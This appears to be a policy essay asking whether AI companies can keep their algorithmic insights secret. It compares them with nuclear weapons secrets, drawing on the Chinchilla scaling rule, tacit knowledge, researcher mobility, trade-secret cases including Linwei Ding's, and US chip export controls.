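Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Their main example is attention, the transformer's central idea, which lets a model weigh which other words matter most as it processes each one. Experts at their workshop said an idea this small could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

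This finding is the judgement of about 20 experts, since nobody has scored a large sample of insights for value and ease of defence. The well-known examples are also ones that companies chose to publish, so the methods they keep secret today could be longer and messier.

### A rule that fits in a sentence

In March 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a short and valuable insight about how large a model a developer with a fixed amount of compute should train, and on how much text.

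Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter (another name for a weight). The total compute is therefore

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. If C is fixed, a developer who doubles the size of the model has to halve the amount of text.

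A 2020 OpenAI paper, which Amodei co-wrote before he founded Anthropic, advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. With ten times the compute, it recommended a model 5.5 times as large but only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice, and most of the largest models of the time trained on only about 300 billion tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) found that the model and the text should grow at about the same rate, so with ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times as large. It estimated the best ratio at around 20 tokens for each parameter, or D = 20N.

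Suppose a company has enough compute for 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Replacing D with 20N in the formula gives C = 120 × N², so N² is 10²² and N is 10¹¹. The company should train a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens.

The whole rule is "train on about 20 tokens for every parameter". *EfficientLLM* (2025), a survey of ways to make language models more efficient, shortens it to "scale model size and data in tandem", which leaves out the number. A spy might not need to hear the rule, because anyone who learned that a successful model had 70 billion parameters and had trained on 1.4 trillion tokens could work out the ratio by division.

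Finding the rule took much more work than repeating it does. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, ranging from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters. They then tested their conclusion against Gopher, DeepMind's own 280-billion-parameter model, which had trained on 300 billion tokens. They used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters, on more than four times the text.

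Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0 per cent. On BIG-bench, another set of tests, Chinchilla scored 65.1 per cent and Gopher 54.4 per cent. Professional-standard forecasters had expected the best model in June 2023 to score 63.4 per cent on MMLU, which Chinchilla exceeded more than a year early. Chinchilla also took less compute to run because it was smaller.

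The comparison does not perfectly isolate the rule's effect. The researchers also changed the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, and slightly changed how they split text into tokens. They had only two training runs at this scale to compare. But three different analyses of their smaller models all supported training a much smaller model than Gopher, so the rule probably explains most of the improvement.

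A rival who overheard the rule could have checked it with fairly little compute. Hoffmann and colleagues compared their rule with the older advice in training runs of 10²¹ operations, less than a five-hundredth of Gopher's compute, and their rule clearly did better. Soviet leaders, by contrast, could not test a spy's account of the plutonium bomb without building the bomb, so they wanted a second spy's account.

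Other insights may be harder to check. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that some improvements save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. A thief who tested such a method on a small model could wrongly conclude that it had little value.

The Chinchilla rule shows how short a valuable insight can be, but it isn't an example of a leak, because DeepMind published it. Developers also no longer treat 20 training tokens per parameter as right for every model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio is best only for getting the lowest training loss, a measure of prediction error, from a fixed training budget. A company with millions of users also pays to run the model, so it may do better with a smaller model trained for longer.

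### A terabyte and a page

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. A page of about 500 words takes up about three kilobytes. The model is therefore more than 300 million times as large as a page of notes.

This makes a big difference to security. Suppose a company lets no more than one gigabyte a day leave its servers (an invented figure). A thief would need 1,000 days, or nearly three years, to smuggle out the weights. The page of notes would use three-millionths of one day's allowance, and a researcher who had memorised it would not need the network.

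Some insights are much longer than a page. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a custom training pipeline, the software that takes a model through every stage of training, which can require tens of thousands of lines of code. That is too much to pass on in conversation, but 50,000 lines at 40 characters each come to only two megabytes, about the size of a phone photo. All 10,000 pages that the Soviet spies sent would come to about 30 megabytes as plain text.

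A training pipeline is therefore too long to memorise but easy to carry on a memory stick. A company is more likely to catch someone who copies files than someone who remembers a sentence, because copying can leave a record, though the company still has to notice it. Situational Awareness quotes a US indictment of a Google employee who allegedly copied source code into Apple's Notes app, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his own account. According to the indictment, this helped him avoid immediate detection.

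Most of the measured gain in training efficiency seems to have come from short ideas. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the progress in language models up to 2023 by training small models with and without particular improvements, then estimating the effects at larger scales. Two changes, the switch from LSTMs to transformers and the Chinchilla rule, made up 88 per cent of the gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. LSTMs are an older design that processes text one word at a time.

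Most of the other improvements they tested saved less than a factor of two each. Multiplying the separate savings gave a factor of 21.7, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. A thief who collected a dozen small tricks would probably gain less from combining them than their separate results suggest.

This is decent evidence that the best ideas are compact, but it leaves out much of the engineering. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the results for large models are extrapolations. The researchers also counted only savings in arithmetic. Methods for splitting a training run across many chips make it practical to train a large model, but they may not reduce the arithmetic, and they tend to need a lot of code. A thief could learn the most important ideas in an afternoon and still lack the software to use them at full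 scale.

### What a leak is worth in compute

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues calculated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the Chinchilla rule cut the compute required for a given result by a factor of two to four in the largest models of the time. Gundlach and colleagues put the factor at 3.7 for models of 2023. If a company using the rule spends $100 million on a training run, a rival that doesn't know the rule would have to spend $200 million to $400 million to get an equally good model. The rule would therefore save the company $100 million to $300 million on that run, at least as much as Amodei's phrase "$100 million secrets" suggests.

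Researchers have also estimated the combined effect of a typical year's improvements. RAND's figure of roughly threefold comes from the 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, who examined over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a December 2025 paper by Ho, Denain and colleagues from the research institute Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gave higher figures with a very wide range.

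| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1 times | None given |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2.8 times | 1.8 to 5.3 times |
| Amodei, at the Council on Foreign Relations | About 4 times | None given |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), most capable models | About 6 times | 1 to 50 times |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), most efficient algorithms | About 9 times | 3 to 40 times |

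The 2025 paper has such a wide range because its method is sensitive to one number that is hard to measure. The researchers combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. They then estimated how much of each year's improvement came from better algorithms and how much from extra compute by looking at families of models that a developer had trained with the same recipe at different sizes. Comparing models within a family shows how much extra compute helps on its own.

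The researchers had enough data for only three families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. The Llama 2 models implied that algorithms improved fourfold a year, and the Llama 3.1 models implied twentyfold. They were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to leave it out. The bottom of their range, a factor of one, would mean no progress, which is hard to believe given the other evidence. A gain of two to six times a year seems a reasonable reading of all these estimates.

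Chips improve more slowly than algorithms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. At that rate, chips take a little over four years to improve threefold. A company that was a year behind on algorithms and stole everything it had missed would gain about as much as it would from four years of better chips.

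The yearly figures cover progress across the whole field, but a thief would rarely get all of it, and companies publish some of it anyway. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner goes further and says that American secrets could be worth as much to a rival as having 10 to 100 times more compute. He assumes that algorithms improve by a factor of about three a year, so his range equals two to four years of progress. That estimate is plausible only if the rival would otherwise fall that far behind and steals most of what it lacks.

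A secret's value also depends on who receives it. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, a transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and one twenty-ninth as much to reach a higher level. The same stolen idea can therefore save a large company many times more compute than it saves a small one.

### Short secrets about the bomb

One objection is that the central ideas of nuclear weapons are short too. The plutonium bomb works by squeezing plutonium with explosives. Fermi's graphite result and the advice to enrich uranium by gaseous diffusion would each fit in a sentence.

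Some nuclear secrets are also compact, so compactness alone cannot make AI secrets harder to protect. The bigger difference is how much work the recipient has left to do. With Fermi's measurement, German physicists would have known that graphite could work, but they would still have had to obtain many tonnes of very pure graphite and uranium and then build a reactor. A company that was already training large language models had the chips, software and staff it needed, so it could use the Chinchilla rule by changing two numbers in its plan for the next run and collecting more text.

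### How trading firms keep theirs

Some businesses do protect secrets this small. Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness gives the example of quantitative trading firms, which use computer models to find patterns in market prices and can lose their advantage if competitors learn which patterns they trade on.

The comparison shows that compact secrets do not always leak. It is weaker evidence about how often they leak, because it relies on what a few people told him, and firms have little reason to announce that they have lost a secret. Jane Street, the firm he names, sued its rival Millennium Management and two former traders in April 2024, alleging that the traders had taken a valuable strategy with them. The defendants denied it, and the parties settled that December.

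Trading firms also have an advantage over AI companies because a trading strategy usually earns less as more firms use it, which gives a thief a strong reason not to share it. A better training method, however, saves just as much compute no matter how many companies use it. Trading firms mostly worry about competitors, while AI companies also have to worry about foreign intelligence services. Aschenbrenner thinks security like a secretive hedge fund's would help a great deal against ordinary commercial spying, but that only government help could stop a determined effort by China.

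His case for optimism also depends on confining the details of a breakthrough to the few dozen people who need them, even if many more know the basic idea. This could work well for a training pipeline, whose details fill thousands of lines of code. It would not have worked for the Chinchilla rule, because the basic idea included nearly everything worth stealing.

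## What know-how only people can carry, and how freely they move

The Chinchilla rule is easy to steal because anyone who knows it can state it in one sentence. Experienced AI researchers also know many things they would struggle to explain, and so did the people who designed nuclear weapons. A stolen file doesn't contain that kind of knowledge, so a rival has to learn it from scratch or hire somebody who already has it.

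The argument's third premise is that hiring is easy in AI because researchers change employers often and take what they know with them. This is largely right, and AI differs more from nuclear weapons in this respect than in compactness. But one person rarely knows a whole system, so a departing researcher is much more useful to a company that already trains large models than to one starting from nothing.

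### What weapons designers could not write down

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that designing a bomb depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which nobody has fully written down. They contrast this with explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols, copy, and send to strangers. Their example of tacit knowledge is riding a bicycle. Most people can do it, but hardly anyone could write adequate instructions, and parents teach it by showing children how and letting them make mistakes.

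They concluded that the world could partly forget how to make nuclear weapons. If every country stopped designing them for about two generations, the last skilled designers might die without training anyone to replace them. A later government could still build a bomb, but it would have to reinvent much of the work, even if it had all the old drawings.

The article, reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), draws its evidence from wartime Los Alamos, interviews with weapons designers and the history of later nuclear programmes.

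Los Alamos needed far more people than its founders expected. In May 1942 Oppenheimer thought about six physicists could solve the bomb's theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory, drawn up that autumn, had room for 43 people, five of them secretaries. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised his friend Edward Teller not to join, saying the design would be easy once somebody had made the plutonium. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Some were there because the project had decided to purify its plutonium on site. Many others worked on engineering problems the physicists had thought were simple, such as adapting a military gun for the uranium bomb.

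MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories, about unclassified matters only. The interviews suggest that decades of experience and much better computers did not remove the need for judgement. By the late 1980s, designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines and some of the world's fastest computers. They still did not trust the programs alone, and they counted a prediction as "pretty good" if the real explosion came within 25 per cent of it. A new designer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. One designer tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook, but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

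Even with documents, later programmes still had much of the work to do. When the Livermore laboratory opened in 1952, its cleared staff could read Los Alamos's data and diagrams, but the two laboratories got on badly and struggled to work together in person. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, failed, and one left the tower that had held the bomb standing. The limits of documents do not entirely explain these failures, because Livermore had deliberately tried a new design.

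Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory. Fuchs was especially helpful, because spying for the Soviets had given him an excellent memory of the work. But the British knew little about working with plutonium metal, and they changed their design twice before the test. In 1944 they had planned an atomic research centre with fewer than 400 staff for both reactors and weapons, but by the start of 1952 the programme employed more than 1,000 people on weapons alone.

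American officials said Pakistan, too, needed several years to master a design that China had already tested. One of them remarked that having the recipe "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Iraq bought specialised furnaces, high-speed cameras and relevant software in the 1980s but had not finished a practical design by 1991. Its main weakness was a shortage of skilled people.

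MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge some weaknesses in this evidence. Many weapons designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, so they had a reason to say that only testing could teach good judgement, although colleagues who supported a ban did not dispute this. Most of the designers had also worked on advanced weapons with small margins for error, and a crude bomb might need less skill. It is also unclear how long design alone would have taken, because nearly every country developing a bomb was also making its own fissile material.

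The main difficulty for their argument is that the first test by each later nuclear state seems to have worked, usually without help from anyone who had built a bomb before. A lack of tacit knowledge probably made these programmes slower and more expensive without stopping them. Dennis takes a similar view in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal.

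### How much of AI training is tacit

In March 2025 Amodei spoke of secrets that were "a few lines of code". In August 2025 he told the Stripe co-founder John Collison, on the podcast Cheeky Pint, that the real secrets were in engineering implementation. The two remarks are compatible, because a short idea can be worth $100 million to a company that has already done the engineering and much less to one that hasn't.

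However, a large part of engineering implementation is code, which a thief can copy. The tacit part is knowing why the engineers wrote the code that way and what to do when it stops working. A large training run can fail for undocumented reasons. Someone who has seen the same fault before may recognise it in minutes, while a newcomer might spend weeks ruling out other causes.

Research judgement is closer to what the weapons designers described. A company can't afford to try every idea at full scale, so its researchers have to guess from small experiments which ones will still help in a large run. Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most valuable improvements save much less compute at small scale, which makes guessing difficult. A researcher who has seen many ideas succeed or fail at full scale should guess better than one who has only read about them.

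Most knowledge of failed experiments is unwritten rather than tacit, though people often count it as tacit too. A researcher can easily say "we spent six months on that and it didn't work". That sentence may never appear in a document worth stealing, but it could save a rival the same six months. The advice to enrich uranium by gaseous diffusion was useful in the same way.

Even the news that something is possible can help others do it. After the British test in 1952, French officials stopped believing that only a superpower could build a bomb, and their government committed to a weapons programme in 1954. AI companies reveal this kind of information whenever they release a model with a new ability.

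Some know-how comes from customers. Amodei said on Cheeky Pint that many models seem good at coding but aren't good at it in the ways that matter to users. He added that a company that sells only through other businesses may struggle to know "where the model really needs to go". A rival would not gain this understanding by stealing Anthropic's training code, but it might by hiring the employees who read customer complaints.

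An AI company can probably rebuild missing tacit knowledge faster than a weapons programme could, for a few reasons:

- Copies of software are identical. No two batches of weapons material were ever quite the same, and written specifications always left gaps for skilled workers to fill. In the late 1980s Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 requests a month for each weapon system, asking whether a part with a nick or scratch would still work.
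- Developers can see inside a training run. Weapons designers could not put instruments where they most wanted measurements, because the bomb would then have failed to work. AI developers can record nearly any number in a run, stop it, and start again from a saved copy.
- Small experiments are cheap. A nuclear test was so expensive and politically sensitive that designers got few chances to learn from one. An AI researcher can train a small model, change one thing and train it again.

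These advantages shrink as training runs grow. Amodei gave Collison a deliberately simple example in which a company's models cost $100 million, then $1 billion, then $10 billion to train. If costs rose like that, few people would get to practise on the largest models, and their experience would be about as scarce as a nuclear weapons designer's.

### Why hiring gets round the problem

Tacit knowledge protects a company much better against hackers than against rivals that hire its staff. A hacker who steals a document gets only what its author wrote down. A rival that hires the author can ask them questions, show them a training run that has gone wrong, and learn from how they fix it. The author can also pass on their judgement to new colleagues, as senior weapons designers did when they reviewed younger designers' results.

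Hiring experienced people would not have been enough for most nuclear programmes. Britain had many, but its knowledge was still patchy because Los Alamos had divided the work among thousands. A large AI model is also the work of many people, so a researcher who prepared the data may know little about how the company keeps thousands of chips running together.

How much a new recruit can do depends on what their colleagues already know. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that written instructions are never quite complete, so the recipient has to fill the gaps from experience. This works only if the recipient comes from the same or a similar technical culture. Soviet engineers in 1945 had to learn much of the bomb's technology for the first time. By contrast, two companies that train large language models already have a lot in common, so someone who moves from one to the other may need to supply only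 the few missing pieces.

The nuclear labour market was also tiny. Estimates of the number of good weapons designers in the United States in the late 1980s ranged from about 50 to 70, down from a peak of about 80 around 1976. They worked at two laboratories, both serving the US government. A designer could move from one to the other, but taking a better-paid job with a foreign competitor would have been a serious crime. Among the well-documented programmes that followed America's, only Britain's had much personal contact with people who had already built a bomb.

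Amodei's career shows how much more freely AI researchers can move between employers. He said on Cheeky Pint that he had worked at Baidu, a Chinese internet company, then at Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, and then at OpenAI, before starting Anthropic. He now runs one of OpenAI's main competitors. The nuclear equivalent would be a physicist who worked on the Soviet bomb, moved to Los Alamos and then left to open his own weapons laboratory.

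He also estimated that three to six companies had the skill to build frontier models and enough money to keep doing so. With so few employers, a researcher who wants to leave their job but stay at the frontier will usually have to join a direct competitor.

Companies can persuade people to stay, and not only with money. Anthropic gave its seven co-founders equal shares, against nearly everyone's advice, and Amodei, its chief executive, credits their trust in one another with keeping the company united as it grew. But he is praising his own company, and founders have more reason to stay than most employees do.

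Even a loyal workforce loses some people. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30 people know the details of a method and each has a 10 per cent chance of leaving in a given year. The chance that all 30 stay for the year is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. If the company cuts each person's chance of leaving to 2 per cent a year, the chance that all 30 stay rises to 55 per cent for one year, but is only 16 per cent for three years. Better retention can therefore delay the first departure by a year or two, but is unlikely to prevent one for long.

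Many people who leave will go somewhere harmless or keep their promises. But others can do damage without deliberately passing on secrets. A researcher who says "I wouldn't bother with that" in a meeting at a new job may have given away the result of a former employer's expensive experiment, perhaps without noticing.

### What an employer can do in court

American law protects nuclear secrets much more strongly than company secrets. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about weapons design is "restricted data", and people need a government clearance to work with it. The government can also try to stop someone from publishing such information even if they never worked on weapons. In 1979 it went to court to stop the publication of Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb.

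The strategy backfired, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi. The case drew attention to Morland's article and effectively confirmed some of his guesses. Other people then started looking for hydrogen bomb secrets on principle. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union found a 1956 weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library because somebody had declassified it by mistake.

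An AI company has to rely mainly on contracts and trade-secret law to protect what its researchers know. In a non-disclosure agreement, an employee promises to keep certain information confidential. A non-compete clause stops an employee from joining a competitor for a set period, but California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, bans these clauses. A researcher there can therefore leave one company and immediately join a rival, and the old employer can object only to what they take or reveal.

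This is easier to enforce for documents than for a remembered sentence. Even with documents, the employer may struggle, as Comet Technologies found when it sued XP Power. Comet makes radio-frequency equipment that chip factories use, so the know-how in dispute matters to AI, though neither firm is an AI company. Three senior engineers left Comet for XP in 2018, allegedly with thousands of confidential documents.

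A jury found that XP had misused three of Comet's secrets and awarded Comet $40 million. The judge added more than $17 million for legal fees and ordered XP to stop using the secrets. In July 2026 a federal appeals court overturned all of this and sent the case back for a new trial. The National Law Review's *A $40 Million Jury Instruction Error Sends Trade Secret Dispute Back* (2026) explains that the judge had told the jury that XP had to prove others could easily have found the information by lawful means, when the federal law required Comet to prove that they could not.

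The two sides' experts disagreed about whether a competitor could have worked out parts of the secrets from public sources or by taking products apart. According to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Reverses $40 Million Trade Secret Verdict*, proving theft does not prove that the stolen information was a trade secret.

An AI company suing over a training method could face the same difficulty. Several companies often work on similar problems, and one of them may publish a paper that comes close to the disputed method. The defendant can then say that its own researchers developed the idea, or got most of it from the paper. If the idea was only in a former employee's head, the company suing may have no evidence to disprove this.

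Comet's case also shows how slow the courts can be, since it still had no final result eight years after the engineers left. By the estimate that RAND's researchers cite, the compute needed for a given AI result would halve about twelve times in that period. A damages award could still compensate the owner and discourage others, but it would come far too late to stop a rival from using the method while it mattered.

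### The case of Linwei Ding

The best-known criminal case over AI secrets also depended on copied files. The defendant was Linwei Ding, the Google employee whose indictment Aschenbrenner quotes. Ding came to the United States from China in 2010 to study for a master's degree, worked for several Silicon Valley companies, and joined Google as a software engineer in 2019.

Ding uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. By about June 2022, he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, which proposed to build systems for training large AI models. He did not tell Google about either company. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, he had an intern use his Google badge to make it seem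 that he was at the office. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000, and the trial evidence came to over 2,000 pages. The files described Google's specialised AI chips, its networking equipment and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. Most of this falls outside RAND's definition of an algorithmic insight, which excludes compute. It is closer to the engineering Amodei had in mind, so the case is weaker evidence about short training secrets.

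In a November 2023 document, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, Zhisuan said it had experience with Google's platform of ten thousand chips and that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". The company was advertising Ding's experience, which he would have had without the files. If he had resigned in 2022 and copied nothing, prosecutors would have had a much weaker case, or perhaps none. The files may still have been valuable to Zhisuan, since Ding could not have remembered 2,000 pages of technical detail.

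In January 2026 a San Francisco jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which here meant stealing them to benefit the Chinese government. An FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage (The Indian Express, *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company*, 2026). The evidence included Ding's application to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai, in which he wrote that he would help China build computing infrastructure "on par with the international level".

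Ding's lawyers then tried to overturn the verdict. In June the judge, Vince Chhabria, rejected their claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury. In August he accepted another argument and acquitted Ding of espionage. He found too little evidence that, when Ding copied the files, he knew or intended that this would benefit the Chinese government. Ding applied to the Shanghai programme several months after the last upload, so the application could not easily show what he had intended a year earlier. Chhabria's ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

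The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. Chhabria, who by then was calling the theft "systematic" and "brazen", said the standard range of zero to six months did not reflect the seriousness of the offence. Ding must also pay Google more than $189,000, plus a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*.

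A British court, by comparison, sentenced Fuchs to 14 years. A sentence of under a year may still deter an engineer with a good career to lose, but probably not someone whom a foreign government has promised money and a safe place to live.

In October 2026 the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to Ding, according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

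## Whether access to chips limits what a thief can do

Linwei Ding's start-up advertised that it only had to copy and upgrade Google's platform of ten thousand chips. But it would have needed ten thousand chips of its own, which knowledge of Google's designs would not have supplied. The argument's fourth premise, that chips are a weaker barrier than fissile material, holds up well, mainly because some stolen methods are useful however few chips a thief has. A company short of chips can still train a worse model, or a good one later, whereas a state without enough plutonium can't build a bomb at all. Chips still matter, because American companies have many times more computing power than Chinese ones, and stealing a method doesn't close that gap.

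### Why people compare chips to plutonium

Supporters of controlling AI through its hardware usually point to four properties that chips share with fissile material. Outsiders can detect large numbers of chips, because a data centre for training large models covers a huge site and can use as much electricity as a city. A government can deny chips to a rival, since only one owner can have a given chip. Inspectors can count them, and very few companies can make them. A training method is much harder to detect or count.

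Large AI data centres can be detected fairly well. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to measure a site in Inner Mongolia built by Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. The site is one of the largest AI data centres in China, and they estimated that it has roughly 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

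Counting chips works much less well. Researchers measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (first shipped in 2022) that could do the same arithmetic. In April 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated China's total in two ways, from the supply of chips and from what Chinese models would need. Both estimates came to about 2.8 million, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* claimed accuracy only to within about a factor of ten.

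Even sales figures conflict. The research firm IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. But Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that Nvidia officially shipped no new AI chips to Chinese customers in that period. Smuggled chips might explain part of the difference, since IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it counted.

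The comparison with plutonium also fits RAND's point that a stolen recipe helps only someone with the compute, data and engineers to carry it out. But some recipes need very little compute. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out post-training and inference methods, which can need so little that a small team, or even one person, could apply them to a model that anyone can download. Whoever released that model has already done the part of the training that needs the most compute, so limiting access to chips does little to stop a thief from using these methods.

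### What a tenth of the chips can do

Every bomb design needs a minimum amount of fissile material, and with less than that there is no nuclear explosion. Once a country has enough for one bomb, extra material lets it build more bombs.

Training has no such minimum. The company in the Chinchilla example had enough compute, 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of text. By the same rule, a rival with a tenth of the compute should train a model with about 32 billion parameters on about 630 billion tokens, because both numbers fall by the square root of ten. The smaller model would make more mistakes, but people could still use it.

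The rival could instead train the full-sized model and take ten times as long, if its chips had enough memory. Or it could wait for algorithms to improve. If they became three times as efficient each year, the rival could match the leader's original model after a little over two years without buying more chips.

A rival doesn't need the best chips either. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the US National Security Council, said in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that a developer can combine large numbers of weaker chips. This has limits, because the chips have to exchange data constantly during training, but he thought total computing power mattered most.

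AI might still have a different kind of threshold, such as a model that can do AI research by itself. A model just short of that could be far less useful, and a country that got there two years late might never catch up. Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness that even a lead of months could be militarily decisive. If he is right, having fewer chips could be nearly as bad as having too little plutonium. However, nobody knows how much compute such a model would take, so a government can't be confident that a given limit on chips falls below the threshold.

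### How much of a lead survives a theft

A simple formula separates what a thief can steal from what a thief still has to buy:

Effective compute = chips × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose the leader has 10 units of chips and its methods have an efficiency of 9. Its rival has 1 unit of chips and methods with an efficiency of 1. The rival then steals all of the leader's methods.

| | Chips | Efficiency | Effective compute | Leader's advantage |
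|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 10 | 9 | 90 | |
| Rival before the theft | 1 | 1 | 1 | 90 to 1 |
| Rival after the theft | 1 | 9 | 9 | 10 to 1 |
| Thief with no chips | 0 | 9 | 0 | Total |

The theft makes the rival's chips nine times as useful, but it can't do more than that because the remaining advantage is all hardware. A thief with no chips gains nothing. Most countries that might have stolen a bomb design in 1950 were similarly limited because they had no plutonium, but every serious competitor in AI has chips.

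If the rival's effective compute also grows at the frontier's rate of about fourteenfold a year, a leader with a 90-to-1 advantage is about 20 months ahead, and a leader with a 10-to-1 advantage is about 10 months ahead. The theft therefore roughly halves the lead.

This probably overstates the thief's gain, because some of the methods Gundlach and colleagues tested save less in smaller training runs. If the stolen methods gave the thief an efficiency of only 5, the leader would keep an 18-to-1 advantage.

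But the example also assumes that the leader keeps its tenfold advantage in chips. Aschenbrenner feared in 2024 that China might outbuild the United States, because he expected gigantic data centres to be much easier to build there. If the rival also had 10 units of chips, it would match the leader as soon as it had the methods.

### What the American rules forbid

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it loosened part of the ban in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had by default refused licences for certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, an improved version of the H100. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Federal Register, 2026) replaced that default with case-by-case review. The rule limits total shipments of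 each product to China and Macau to half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. Nvidia's newer and more powerful Blackwell chips remain off limits.

Until recently, Chinese companies could legally rent many of the chips they could not buy. The chips stayed in a data centre in Malaysia, say, and engineers in China used them over the internet. A bomb maker has no such option, because the fissile material has to be in the bomb.

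A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that the supplier knows will give companies based in or owned from China more than a set amount of computing power. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* calculates that the limit equals about 760 H100s. If a data centre won't provide enough information about its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows it needs a licence, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Existing providers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

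The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted, with an exemption for many American buyers. It has some large gaps:

- It does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this.
- It exempts computing used only for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that chooses the next video to show. BIS will have to check that customers don't use the same chips to train language models.
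- BIS will decide on licences case by case and has not said which factors it will consider.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the same rule scrapped a Biden-era control on exporting model weights. Little changed in practice, because BIS had already said in 2025 that it would not enforce the wider regulation containing that control. But the government now puts most of its effort into controlling chips, which leaves most of the work of protecting weights and methods to the companies that own them.

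### How many chips China gets anyway

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China has access to computing power equal to 4.6 million H100s, rising to 8.8 million in 2027. American-designed chips will provide about 65 per cent of the 2027 total, according to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on the study by ServerNews. The institute also estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training AI as China.

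Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total at the time, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and news investigations pointed to nearly 300,000. The researchers had to guess how much smuggling goes undetected, and assumed that investigators and journalists detect between 10 and 80 per cent of it.

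One disputed case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of only about 86,000. The missing chips may not all have gone to China, and US authorities are still investigating. Historians know of no country that built its first bomb from smuggled fissile material, though some suspect Israel of taking uranium from a Pennsylvania plant in the 1960s.

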